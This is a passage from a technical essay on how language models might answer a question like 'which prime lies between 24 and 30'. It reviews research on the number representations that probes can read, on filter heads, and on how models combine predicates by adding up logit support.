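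Its proof embeds each number *n* = *mT* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder, at the point *Ar* + *Bm* on a line. With *T* = 3, *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.01, the numbers 24 to 29 sit at 0.08, 1.08, 2.08, 0.09, 1.09 and 2.09, forming three clusters that a probe separates easily. With *B* = 10, they sit at 80, 81, 82, 90, 91 and 92. The remainders now alternate along the line, and a linear classifier for three classes can cut it into at most three stretches, so it cannot separate them. The power at period 3 is the same in both cases because it depends only on *A*. Whether a probe can read the remainder depends on how far apart the groups are compared with the spread inside each group.

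The same thing happens in trained networks. The researchers trained three networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then used linear probes to read out remainders and scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. A transformer reached 96% for the remainder after division by 2 and 85% for division by 10. A Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a compact memory from token to token, reached 95% and 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance for every divisor, although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Most of the variation in its embeddings lay along a few directions, which obscured the periodic signal. When the researchers gave the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, its scores rose to 85% for division by 2 and 39% for division by 10.

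The prime query depends on the remainders that were hardest to read. In the same 300-million-parameter transformer, the probes for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. The study's other experiments suggest that the decimal system is the reason. Transformers trained only on long addition problems in base 10 learned clean remainders for 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15. Everyday text usually writes numbers in base 10, where the last digit doesn't show whether a number is a multiple of 3.

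However, the transformer does learn remainders from the context in which numbers appear. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each document with numbers from other documents, its score for 10 fell from 85% to 29%. When they drew every number at random and kept only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The peaks remained after both changes. Given enough text, a model might therefore learn about multiples of 3 from context.

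Larger models do seem to have learned it. An appendix gives scores for eight pretrained models, with the following results for the four divisors needed to test whether a number below 100 is prime.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 |
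| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 100.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 |

The embeddings of Llama-3-8B thus contain everything a linear sieve needs to tell 29 from 27, but those of GPT-2 do not. Among these models, only DeepSeek-V3 has a readable remainder after division by 7, with a score equivalent to about 87% correct answers. Size matters within the Llama family but does not explain all the differences between models, since Mamba-2.8B beats the much larger Falcon-Mamba-7B on remainders after division by 3. The researchers tested each probe on numbers left out of its training, so the scores reflect a regular pattern rather than memorised answers.

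The probes don't show whether any model uses these remainders to judge primality. A score near zero also doesn't mean that a model lacks the remainder altogether, because the probes in this table read only the embeddings, and later layers could still compute it. For numbers of up to six digits, the researchers probed a middle layer instead. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 scored at chance there too, in all seven models tested, which did not include DeepSeek-V3. The researchers reported no score for division by 3.

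Llama-3-8B shows no sign of the remainder after division by 7, even though its embeddings identify each number very precisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe designed for embeddings that contain a mixture of waves. On models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, the probe recovered the exact value of nearly every number from 0 to 999, including numbers it had not seen in training. But the waves that identify a number need not include one with period 7, and if they don't, the model has to do further work to get that remainder.

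Kadlčík and colleagues also found some causal evidence that models use the wave pattern. Four numbers in the smallest Llama model had embeddings that didn't match the pattern. When the researchers adjusted these embeddings to fit, the model's error rate on additions with those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Although the pattern is common, it apparently isn't necessary for representing numbers. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B barely show it, yet the model gets more than 99% of additions and subtractions right.

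### What small networks learn about divisors and primes

The pretrained models seem to learn 2 and 5 first, then 3, and 7 only at the largest size. Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, saw a similar order as individual networks trained. He trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to one million, given as digits in various bases.

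In base 10, the network learned only greatest common divisors that are products of 2s and 5s. When the correct answers were 25, 26, 27, 28 and 29, its answers were 25, 2, 1, 4 and 1. It gave the same answer for 27 and 29, and a model that used only the last digits would probably confuse those two numbers in the prime query as well. Charton inferred from the answers, without examining the network's internal vectors, that it compares the last one or two digits of each number with the possible endings of multiples.

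Training on more small numbers helped a great deal. In base 10, the network then learned 2, 4 and 5 within three epochs of 300,000 examples each. It took up to 25 epochs to learn 3 and 8, up to 220 for 7 and 9, and up to 750 for 11. The best networks, which used much larger bases, learned all the primes up to 23, but they still output 1 for pairs whose greatest common divisor was any of the 16 primes from 29 to 97. Also making large common divisors more frequent in training raised the best result to 91 correct answers out of the first 100 divisors.

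The networks often learned new divisors suddenly. In base 1000, which resembles how Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, one network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 then jumped from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs. A language model might learn to check for divisibility by 3 just as suddenly, though *Convergent Evolution* found that remainders for 2, 5 and 10 became gradually easier to read out during training on text.

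Training strongly pushed Charton's networks to learn divisors, because only that improved their score. Training on ordinary text puts no such pressure on language models. Finding a shared factor is also a different task from deciding that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself.

Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to primality in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*. They turned each integer up to 100 billion into a string of 1s and 0s that describes the shape of its factorisation. Every prime becomes "10", and every product of two different primes becomes "1010". They trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture to continue this sequence from about a thousand preceding tokens. The network never sees numerals. To predict where the next prime falls, it has to learn, for instance, that every second integer in the sequence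 is even.

About three in ten of the network's predicted primes were correct, and it found about three in ten of the actual primes. Near 100 billion only about one number in 25 is prime, so the network did far better than chance. It often mistook products of different primes for primes, as a sieve would if it checked only some of the possible factors. It also gave a low probability to runs of four or more integers in which no number has a repeated prime factor, which can't occur because one of any four consecutive integers is a multiple of 4. Breccia and colleagues take this as consistent with a learned local pattern, but they did not study how the network produces it.

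A third study shows how much easier such tasks become when the remainders are part of the input. Kakkar (2026), in *Neural Prime Sieves*, trained a network of MLP layers, without attention, to sort primes into families such as the twin primes, which differ from another prime by two. The inputs included each prime's remainders after division by the first twelve primes and by several of their products, and its distance from the previous prime. For numbers near 10 billion, ten times larger than any in training, the network still found over 95% of the members of five of the seven families. However, every number it was given was prime, so it did not have to learn to tell primes from other numbers.

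For contrast, Kakkar cites an experiment by Kolpakov and Rocke, in which a tree-based classifier received the raw binary digits of 24-bit integers and identified only 2.2% of the primes. He concludes from their theoretical argument that no model can predict primality from raw integers meaningfully better than chance. That can't be right as stated, because the last binary digit shows whether a number is even, and ruling out even numbers nearly doubles the share of primes among those that remain. Still, the contrast suggests that the form of the input matters more than the size of the network. A language model whose vectors already contain the remainder after division by 3 has a much easier task than one that must derive it from digits.

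### Primality in language models

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features inside language models, lists a feature from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B with the label "prime numbers greater than 1". This looks like direct evidence that the model can recognize primes. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the label.

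The words that the feature promotes suggest that it may respond to discussions of primes rather than to prime numbers. Apart from variants of "prime", they include "composite" and "itself", as in "divisible only by 1 and itself", and none of the top ten is a number. Looking at the texts on which the feature is active would settle this. A feature for the property should be active on a bare 29 and inactive on a bare 27, whereas a feature for the topic might be active on both if the word "prime" came before them. But the entry shows no activations, so the label remains unconfirmed.

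Behavioural tests are scarce too. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT whether each of 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. All of them were, but both models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Across this and two other sets of questions, the models began with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time, so they gave an answer before writing any reasoning.

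These errors may reflect a bias towards answering "No" rather than a failure to judge primality. A model that always answered "No" would score zero on this set, which contains only primes, but about 89% on numbers picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000, because only about 11% of those are prime. Zhang and colleagues chose primes so that each wrong answer would come with a false factorisation they could check. They then asked the models in a new session whether the claimed factors divided the number. Over all three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. For the primes, however, the correct answer to these follow-up questions is also "No", so the same bias could produce the later corrections too.

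The bias can't be absolute, because the error rate on the primality questions fell to 10% or less when the instruction "Let's think step by step" was added. The models were much more accurate with written working than when they answered directly. There seems to be no comparable test of newer models without written reasoning, and results from 2023 are weak evidence about systems of 2026. The study also didn't test numbers below 100, for which memory and a four-prime sieve both work best.

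### Why the limits for large numbers do not apply to 29

Zhang and colleagues explain the errors with a result from complexity theory. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that in a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the circuits can be wider for longer inputs. On this basis, Zhang and colleagues treat primality testing as "inherently sequential", meaning that it takes more steps than one pass allows.

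The argument assumes that primality testing lies outside TC⁰. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that nobody has proved this. It would follow if primality testing lay outside L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, because L contains TC⁰. The footnote's support for the assumption is that it would be surprising if numbers could be factored with so little memory. But factoring is a different problem. A test can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors, and there is a fast general test for primality but no known fast general method for factoring on ordinary computers.

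Even if the assumption is true, it concerns what happens as numbers get longer without limit. A sieve needs the 25 primes below 100 to test four-digit numbers, the 168 primes below 1,000 for six-digit numbers, and nearly 6 million primes for 16-digit numbers. A network of fixed size will eventually be too small for the sieve, and it will be too small to store a full list of primes even sooner. More efficient primality tests avoid this growth, but the known ones take many sequential steps, so a transformer's depth would become the limit.

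By contrast, for any fixed range of numbers, some network of fixed depth can give the right answers, if only by storing them. The single neuron described above does this for the numbers from 8 to 120, given the right waves. Zhang and colleagues note that their claim holds only for numbers above a certain size, which they don't specify and which is probably far larger than their own examples. To test 9677, a sieve would need the remainders for 25 primes, and a large model has ample room to compute them or store a list instead. GPT-4's mistake on that number more likely came from what it learned in training, or from a habit of answering "No", than from a limit on what transformers can compute in one pass.

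## How attention carries the predicates and matches them to listed items

Attention heads have to carry the predicates from the words "prime", "between", "24" and "30" to the last position, where the model scores its answer. If the prompt lists the candidates, heads can also do part of the work of testing them against the predicates.

### Routes to the last position

Heads at the final colon can copy a predicate directly from the words that state it. The information can also travel in two steps, where heads at "30" collect the whole range condition and a head in a later layer copies the result to the colon. Stopping the colon from attending to "24" would block the direct route but not the route through "30".

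An open query lists no candidates, so the model has to turn a predicate into higher or lower logits for particular numbers, which MLP layers can do at the colon. If the prompt does list candidates, a later attention head can instead use the predicate in its query vector to choose which candidate to read from.

### Telling the lower bound from the upper

If a head simply adds 24 and 30 at one position, the model loses information. In a code that stores size along a line, the sum is 54, the same as for 20 and 34 or 26 and 28. In a code that stores digits, the sum contains the tens digits 2 and 3 and the units digits 4 and 0, which are also the digits of 20 and 34. The range from 20 to 34 contains three primes, 23, 29 and 31, so the mix-up could change the answer.

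Even if the two numbers stay separate, the model must represent which is the lower bound and which is the upper. If it swaps them, the condition becomes "above 30 and below 24", which no number satisfies. With "between 24 and 30", the model could find the lower bound by comparing the two numbers, or by taking the first one, since the smaller number usually comes first. With "greater than 24 and less than 30", it has to record which comparison goes with which number, a problem researchers call binding.

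One solution is to write the two numbers along different directions, as Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found something similar for descriptions of people. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied a trait such as "patient" or "brave". They trained a probe on the vectors at the ends of the sentences, in layer 45 of 64. The probe could learn up to four separate codes, or slots, for the same traits, and it learned which slot to read for each character.

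The probe learned one slot for the current character and another for the previous one. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so a single vector can hold "this person is brave" and "the previous person is patient" separately. The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well, but it was less accurate for characters further back, except for the first in the list.

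The model made only limited use of the second slot. Bogdan and Lindsey could change its answer to "Who came after Alice?" by changing the previous-character information. They could also make the model report that two neighbours had opposite traits, apparently because MLP layers combine the two slots. But the same kind of change had almost no effect on whether the model reported that anyone in the list was tall, or on which name it gave for the tall character. For those questions, the model relied on the vectors at the character's own position.

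By analogy, the vector at "30" could hold 30 as the current number and 24 as the previous one, and an MLP layer there could relate the two. This is a guess, since Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test numbers or bounds.

They did find that binding often fails when two pairings depend on the same word. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at choosing who prepares or consumes what. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 also regularly made mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each pairing had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. "Greater than 24 and less than 30" resembles this easier case, because each bound has its own token and its own comparison word.

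The comparison words might label the bounds directly. Feng and Steinhardt, cited by Bogdan and Lindsey, found that a model ties "food" to "Alice" in "Alice prepares food" by adding a vector from "Alice" to the representation of "food". The verb changes this vector, so "prepares" and "consumes" leave different labels. "Greater than" and "less than" could likewise leave different labels on 24 and 30.

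### Attention to the conditions and correct answers

If heads carry the predicates to the last position, weak attention to the words that state them should go with wrong answers, as it did in the Llama-2 tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2023. Their classifier takes the attention weights from the last token to the words of one condition, in every head and layer, and estimates the probability that the answer meets that condition. For *K* conditions, it multiplies the estimates:

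$$\hat P(\text{all conditions met}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \hat P(V_k = 1)$$

If the estimates were 0.9 for "prime" and 0.6 for the range, multiplying them would give a 54% chance that the answer is correct. This assumes that failures on the two conditions are independent, which they may not be. The estimates would also show that the model is more likely to fail on the range, whereas its confidence in the answer is a single number for the whole query and can't show this.

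For single-condition queries, attention in the earlier layers was often enough to predict wrong answers. With Llama-2 7B and 13B, stopping the computation partway would have saved half the time spent on wrong answers in most datasets, without predicting them less accurately. This suggests that much of the relevant attention happens before the later layers.

But the link between attention and correct answers may not be causal. In the basketball questions, the attention weights also predicted how well known a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three Llama-2 models. A model might attend more to a famous name and also know more about the person, without the attention causing the correct answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that models gave some wrong answers despite attending to the condition. They studied only queries in which every condition must hold, so their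 data can't show how a model distinguishes "and" from "or".

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) defines a later measure, which follows attention while a model writes its answer. For each head, it finds the smallest set *T* of tokens that together receive at least half of the attention. If *S* is the set of tokens that state the conditions and *N* is the number of tokens in the context, the head's score is

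$$c = \frac{|T \cap S|\,/\,|T|}{|S|\,/\,N}$$

For example, if 4 of 20 tokens state conditions and *T* contains 5 tokens, 2 of which state conditions, the score is 0.4/0.2 = 2. A score of 1 means that the head has no preference for tokens that state conditions. The study uses only the heads in the last four layers, so it would miss any computation that finishes in earlier layers.

Both measures would also undervalue a head that has received the predicate and uses it to search a list, because such a head attends to the item that fits and may hardly attend to the word that states the predicate.

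### Filter heads

Sharma and colleagues studied heads of this kind in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then asks for the fruit. In their account, the early layers add facts to each item's vector, for instance that a peach is a fruit. Filter heads in the middle layers then find the item that satisfies the predicate, and later components turn the result into an answer in the requested form.

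To test whether a head's query vector really encodes the predicate, they patched it from one prompt into another. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two prompts:

1. The source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and asks for the fruit. The researchers save the head's query vector at the final colon.
2. The destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle. The head attends to the scooter.
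3. The researchers run the destination prompt again but replace the head's query vector with the saved one. The head now attends to the peach.

The peach did not appear in the source prompt, and the destination prompt was still a request for a vehicle. The transferred query must therefore have carried something like "is a fruit", and the head applied it to a new list.

Patching a single head, such as head 19 in layer 35, changed that head's attention as intended, but the effect was often too weak to change the model's answer. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select a small set of heads whose queries, when replaced together, would raise the logit of the new target and lower those of the other items. The mask selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total.

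They then measured causality, the share of cases in which the patched model gave the new target a higher score than every other listed item. The table shows the results for different kinds of predicate, using only prompts that the model answered correctly without patching. In each model, they had selected the heads using only object categories, so the other rows show whether the same heads work for other kinds of predicate.

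| Predicate | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

For object categories, 79 random heads in the Llama model scored 0.00. The filter heads' score stayed close to 0.8 even when the list contained seven wrong items. In Gemma 2 27B, a query vector from an English prompt also worked in Thai prompts 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have filter heads too, with causality scores of 0.826 and 0.856 for object categories.

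Sharma and colleagues tested whether the query vector encodes the source prompt's answer instead of its predicate. A query that encoded "cherry" might match "peach" because the two are similar. They used source lists that contained no fruit when the question asked for one, and causality was still 0.80, so the effect doesn't depend on the source list containing a valid answer.

The query sometimes also carries the position of the source answer. When the patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item at that position in the new list. Averaging the query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions raised causality by 7 to 10 points, and the table includes this correction.

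To test the keys, the other half of the match, the researchers patched in the "fruit" query and then swapped the key vectors of the fruit and an unrelated item. The heads' attention shifted to the unrelated item, and the model chose it in 78.3% of cases. The items' keys thus carry the properties that the query selects for. This test used only single-token items.

An ablation showed that the model depends heavily on these heads. When the researchers made the 79 heads attend only to the start-of-text token from the last position, accuracy on the test prompts fell from 100% to 22.5%. Disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. Two other tasks were much less affected when the filter heads found for them were disabled. Accuracy was still 89.8% for counting the items of a given kind and 98.6% for saying whether the list contained one. A model may therefore answer "Which of these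 is prime?" and "Is any of these prime?" in different ways.

It is less clear what the filter heads pass on. Sharma and colleagues transferred the heads' outputs from one prompt to another that had the same items in a different order. This raised the logit of the source prompt's answer, but also that of the item now in the answer's old position. The heads may write both the item's identity ("29") and its position ("third"), and later layers could use either.

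Whether filter heads would work for the prime query depends partly on what each number's vector contains by the middle layers. The nationality and landmark results suggest that the relevant fact has to be there already. When the prompt first told the model to recall the people's nationalities, the causality score for nationality rose from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar instruction raised the landmark score from 0.576 to 0.670. If the model has stored "prime" as a fact about 29, a filter head could pick out 29 much as it picks out an actor from a list of people.

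It is more doubtful that the filter heads can check the range. They did not show their usual attention pattern when the task involved rhymes, counting letters or alphabetical order, and a range resembles alphabetical order because both require comparing an item with something else. But the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku match quantities by attention, so the architecture allows this kind of comparison. Sharma and colleagues show a few attention patterns for mathematical prompts in which the filter heads focus on the right items, but they ran no patching or ablation tests on numerical predicates.

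### When the question comes before the list

All of these prompts gave the list first. When the question came first and the queries were patched, causality fell to almost zero, although the model answered just as accurately. With the question already available, the model can test each item while processing it and add a mark to the item's vector if it matches. Heads at the end of the prompt then only need to find the mark.

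Sharma and colleagues compare the two strategies to lazy and eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result either at the point of use or in advance. Their evidence for the marks comes from removing and moving them.

To remove the marks, they replaced each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text that contained no question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. The replacement vectors therefore still contained the information about the items that the model needs, and lacked only information that depended on the question. Guessing among five or six items would be right less than 46% of the time, so the model probably has other ways to find the answer.

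Moving a mark is a stricter test. For example, a prompt might ask for the vehicle among a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. The researchers took the vectors for "Monkey" from a run that asked for an animal, and those for every other item from runs in which that item was not the match, so that only the monkey carried a mark. They also copied the vectors at the last two tokens from a prompt that asked for the fruit, one layer at a time. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model chose the monkey, although neither the vehicle prompt nor the fruit prompt had asked for an animal.

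The planted mark had almost no effect when the question came last. This result is less informative than it looks, because the model processed the items before the question and so couldn't have marked which ones matched it.

The two strategies can operate together. Inserting query vectors from prompts with the question first into prompts with the list first gave a causality of 0.398, so the heads' queries still encode the predicate to some extent even when the model relies mainly on marks.

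A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that models can't rely on such marks as their general method for multiple-choice questions, though they may use them in particular cases. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' findings, since a model can mark items only if the question comes before them. The post's experiments covered only the Llama 3 family.

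For the prime query, the order of the prompt could determine where the model combines the predicates. If the question comes first, attention heads can copy both predicates to the position of each listed number. An MLP layer there can then combine them with a threshold, so that it marks only 29. If the list comes first, the layers at 29 can compute that it is prime, but they have no access to the bounds, which appear later in the prompt. The model then has to apply the range at a later position, for instance through the query vector at the colon.

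### Adding two predicates together

An attention head computes its query by multiplying the vector at its position by a fixed matrix. If earlier layers have added separate "prime" and "in the range" vectors at the colon, the head's query there is, ignoring normalisation, the sum of a "prime" query and a "range" query.

Sharma and colleagues tested such a sum with other predicates. They added the query vectors from two prompts, one asking for a fruit and the other for a vehicle, and inserted the sum into a third prompt that asked for something else. Exactly one item in that prompt's list was a fruit or a vehicle, and the model chose it in 334 of 512 cases (65.2%). They conclude that adding the vectors produces the predicate "fruit or vehicle".

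None of the lists contained an item that met both predicates, so the experiment did not test "and". But the arithmetic of attention suggests what would happen to such an item. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

$$(q_1 + q_2)\cdot k = q_1\cdot k + q_2\cdot k$$

Suppose each listed number has a key with two components. The first is 1 if the number is prime, and the second is 1 if it lies between 24 and 30. The query for "prime" is (1, 0), the query for the range is (0, 1), and their sum is (1, 1). The number 29 has the key (1, 1), so its score is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The table gives the scores for the listed version of the query, along with the attention weights after multiplying the scores by 3 and applying a softmax. The factor of 3 is arbitrary and sharpens the differences.

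| Listed number | Key | Score with the summed query | Weight in one head with the summed query | Average weight in two heads with one predicate each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | (1, 0) | 1 | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| 27 | (0, 1) | 1 | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| 29 | (1, 1) | 2 | 90.7% | 47.6% |
| 33 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The sum is highest for 29 because both predicates add to its score. If no item in the list satisfied both predicates, 23 and 27 would tie for the highest score and share nearly all the attention. This matches the "or" behavior that Sharma and colleagues observed. The same query can therefore behave like "and" or "or", depending on the list.

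The head also gives a correct answer to both questions whenever some item meets both conditions, since 29 is also a valid answer to "Which is prime or between 24 and 30?" When no item meets both, 23 is a correct answer to the "or" question, but the "and" question has no answer. The head cannot indicate this because its attention weights must add up to 1.

The last column of the table shows why it matters whether one head handles both predicates. A softmax turns added scores into multiplied weights, so a head that adds the two predicates' scores gives 29 about 20 times the weight of 23 or 27. If one head attends to primes and another to numbers in the range, their outputs add up, and 29 gets only about twice as much as 23 or 27. Later layers would then have to widen the gap, or the model would have to rely on a smaller advantage for 29.

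Real scores are also unlikely to be exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the range part of the query produces a wave centred on 27 with a period of 20, as the boundary heads do. It then scores 27 at 1, 29 at 0.81, 23 at 0.31 and 33 at −0.31. If the "prime" part adds 1 for each prime, 29 wins with 1.81, ahead of 23 with 1.31 and 27 with 1. But if it adds less than 0.19, 27 wins. And if it adds over 0.5 more for 23 than for 29, the model will choose 23. A strict test of both predicates would reject 23 whatever its "prime" score, because it lies outside the range.

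## Combining predicates by adding up support for each token

In the additive account, the model can answer an open query without a component that tests both conditions, because 29 is the only number whose logit is raised by both predicates. Whether this is enough to select 29 depends on how much support each predicate adds and how many numbers satisfy only one of them.

### Why a sum can act as "and"

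Let *P*(*t*) be 1 if token *t* is a prime and 0 otherwise, and let *R*(*t*) be 1 if it lies in the range. Suppose the word "prime" leads the layers to add *s*ₚ to the logit of every prime, and the range leads them to add *s*ᵣ to the logit of every number inside it. If *b* stands for everything else that affects a token's logit, then

$$z_t = b_t + s_P\,P(t) + s_R\,R(t)$$

and the softmax turns this into the probability

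$$p(t) = \frac{e^{b_t}\; e^{s_P P(t)}\; e^{s_R R(t)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. The logits add, but their effects on the probability multiply. With a support of 4 from each predicate, meeting one condition makes a token about 55 times as probable, and meeting both makes it about 3,000 times as probable. As the support grows, the numbers that fail either condition end up with almost no probability, so the sum behaves more and more like a strict "and".

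How much support is enough depends on how many numbers meet only one of the conditions. Suppose the only possible answers are the tokens from 0 to 99, and *b* is the same for all of them. There are 24 primes outside the range, four composites inside it, and 71 numbers that meet neither condition. Dividing the numerator and *Z* by 29's own term gives

$$p(29) = \frac{1}{1 + 24\,e^{-s_R} + 4\,e^{-s_P} + 71\,e^{-(s_P+s_R)}}$$

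| Support from "prime" | Support from the range | Probability of 29 | The other 24 primes together | 25 to 28 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 3.1 | 4.9 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The number 29 ranks first in every row, so greedy decoding would always pick it. Sampling is less reliable. With a support of 6 for "prime" and 2 for the range, each of the 24 other primes has a probability of only about 3%, but the model would pick one of them three times out of four.

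Four of the rows divide the same total support of 8, with very different results. The best split for this total, shown in the last row, gives the range more than half, because support from the range has to separate 29 from the 24 other primes, while support from "prime" only has to separate it from four composites.

The right token is harder to pick out from a larger set of candidates. With Llama 3's thousand number tokens, 168 of which are prime, a support of 4 from each predicate would give 29 a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.65. But raising it back to 0.65 takes only about 1.8 more support from each predicate, because the support needed grows with the logarithm of the number of near misses.

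### Separate contributions in factual recall

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that models add up support in this way when they complete statements of fact. It mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The answer must be associated with the Colosseum and must be a country. Rome meets only the first condition and Spain only the second, while Italy meets both.

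To measure what each component contributes, they multiplied its output by the unembedding vectors, which gives that component's term in the logit sum. They also split each attention head's term into one part for each token the head read from. Some heads, which they call subject heads, read from "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it. Relation heads read from "country" and raise the logits of many countries, regardless of the landmark. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token also raise many countries' logits, without favouring the correct one.

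Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each increase support for the correct answer and their effects on the other tokens differ. The correct answer need not be the token that any one component supports most. The second condition excludes identical components that only make the model more confident.

Subject heads also act when their output isn't useful. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them substantially raises the logit of "basketball". In an additive model, this need not change the answer, because no component that responds to "country" supports "basketball". An additive model should also give fairly high scores to answers that meet just one condition, and such answers did appear near the top of Pythia's output.

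However, the contributions are not fully separate. Even the part of a mixed head's contribution that comes from the relation words often favours the correct answer, because earlier layers have already moved information about the subject to those words. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so these models may do more of the combining before they score the tokens.

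The factual task is also easier than the prime query in one respect, because a single head can nearly determine the answer. A subject head often specialises in one category, such as sports, so when it reads "Kobe Bryant" it mostly adds support for "basketball". In the prime query, neither "prime" nor the range by itself comes close to picking out 29.

### Neurons that respond to ranges and remainders

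Arithmetic is a closer match, since the candidates are numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each prompt had a single-token answer that the model got right.

The researchers first patched each attention head and MLP layer with its activation from a prompt that has a different answer. They found that in Llama 3 8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. They then replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, which they measured by comparing the correct answer's logit with the highest logit.

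Within those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep performance high. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder or a pattern of digits. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and argue that the model finds the answer by adding up support from many of them.

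The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 would support 31 numbers if it included both ends, and neurons for results ending in 8 would narrow these down to 158, 168 and 178. Another neuron with a narrower or shifted range could then favor 158 over the other two, so none of these neurons would have to represent 158 itself.

An automated procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicts, so a matched neuron need not follow the heuristic exactly. The researchers defined the types by looking at the neurons' activity, and they acknowledge that this may favour patterns that people easily recognise.

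Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics affect accuracy. In the first, the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type. Accuracy on the prompts that the heuristic applies to fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other prompts. It did not fall further partly because other types of heuristic also supported the correct answer. In the second experiment, for each prompt, the researchers disabled neurons from the heuristics that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

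These results show that the neurons are necessary, but not that their effects add up. Neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often provide information for later layers instead of promoting an answer directly, so some of the combining happens inside the network.

Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of mistakes fits the additive account better. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it answered incorrectly had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. If the prime query works similarly, a model could have components for both conditions and still answer 23 or 27 because those components support 29 too weakly.

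### Approximate size and exact remainders

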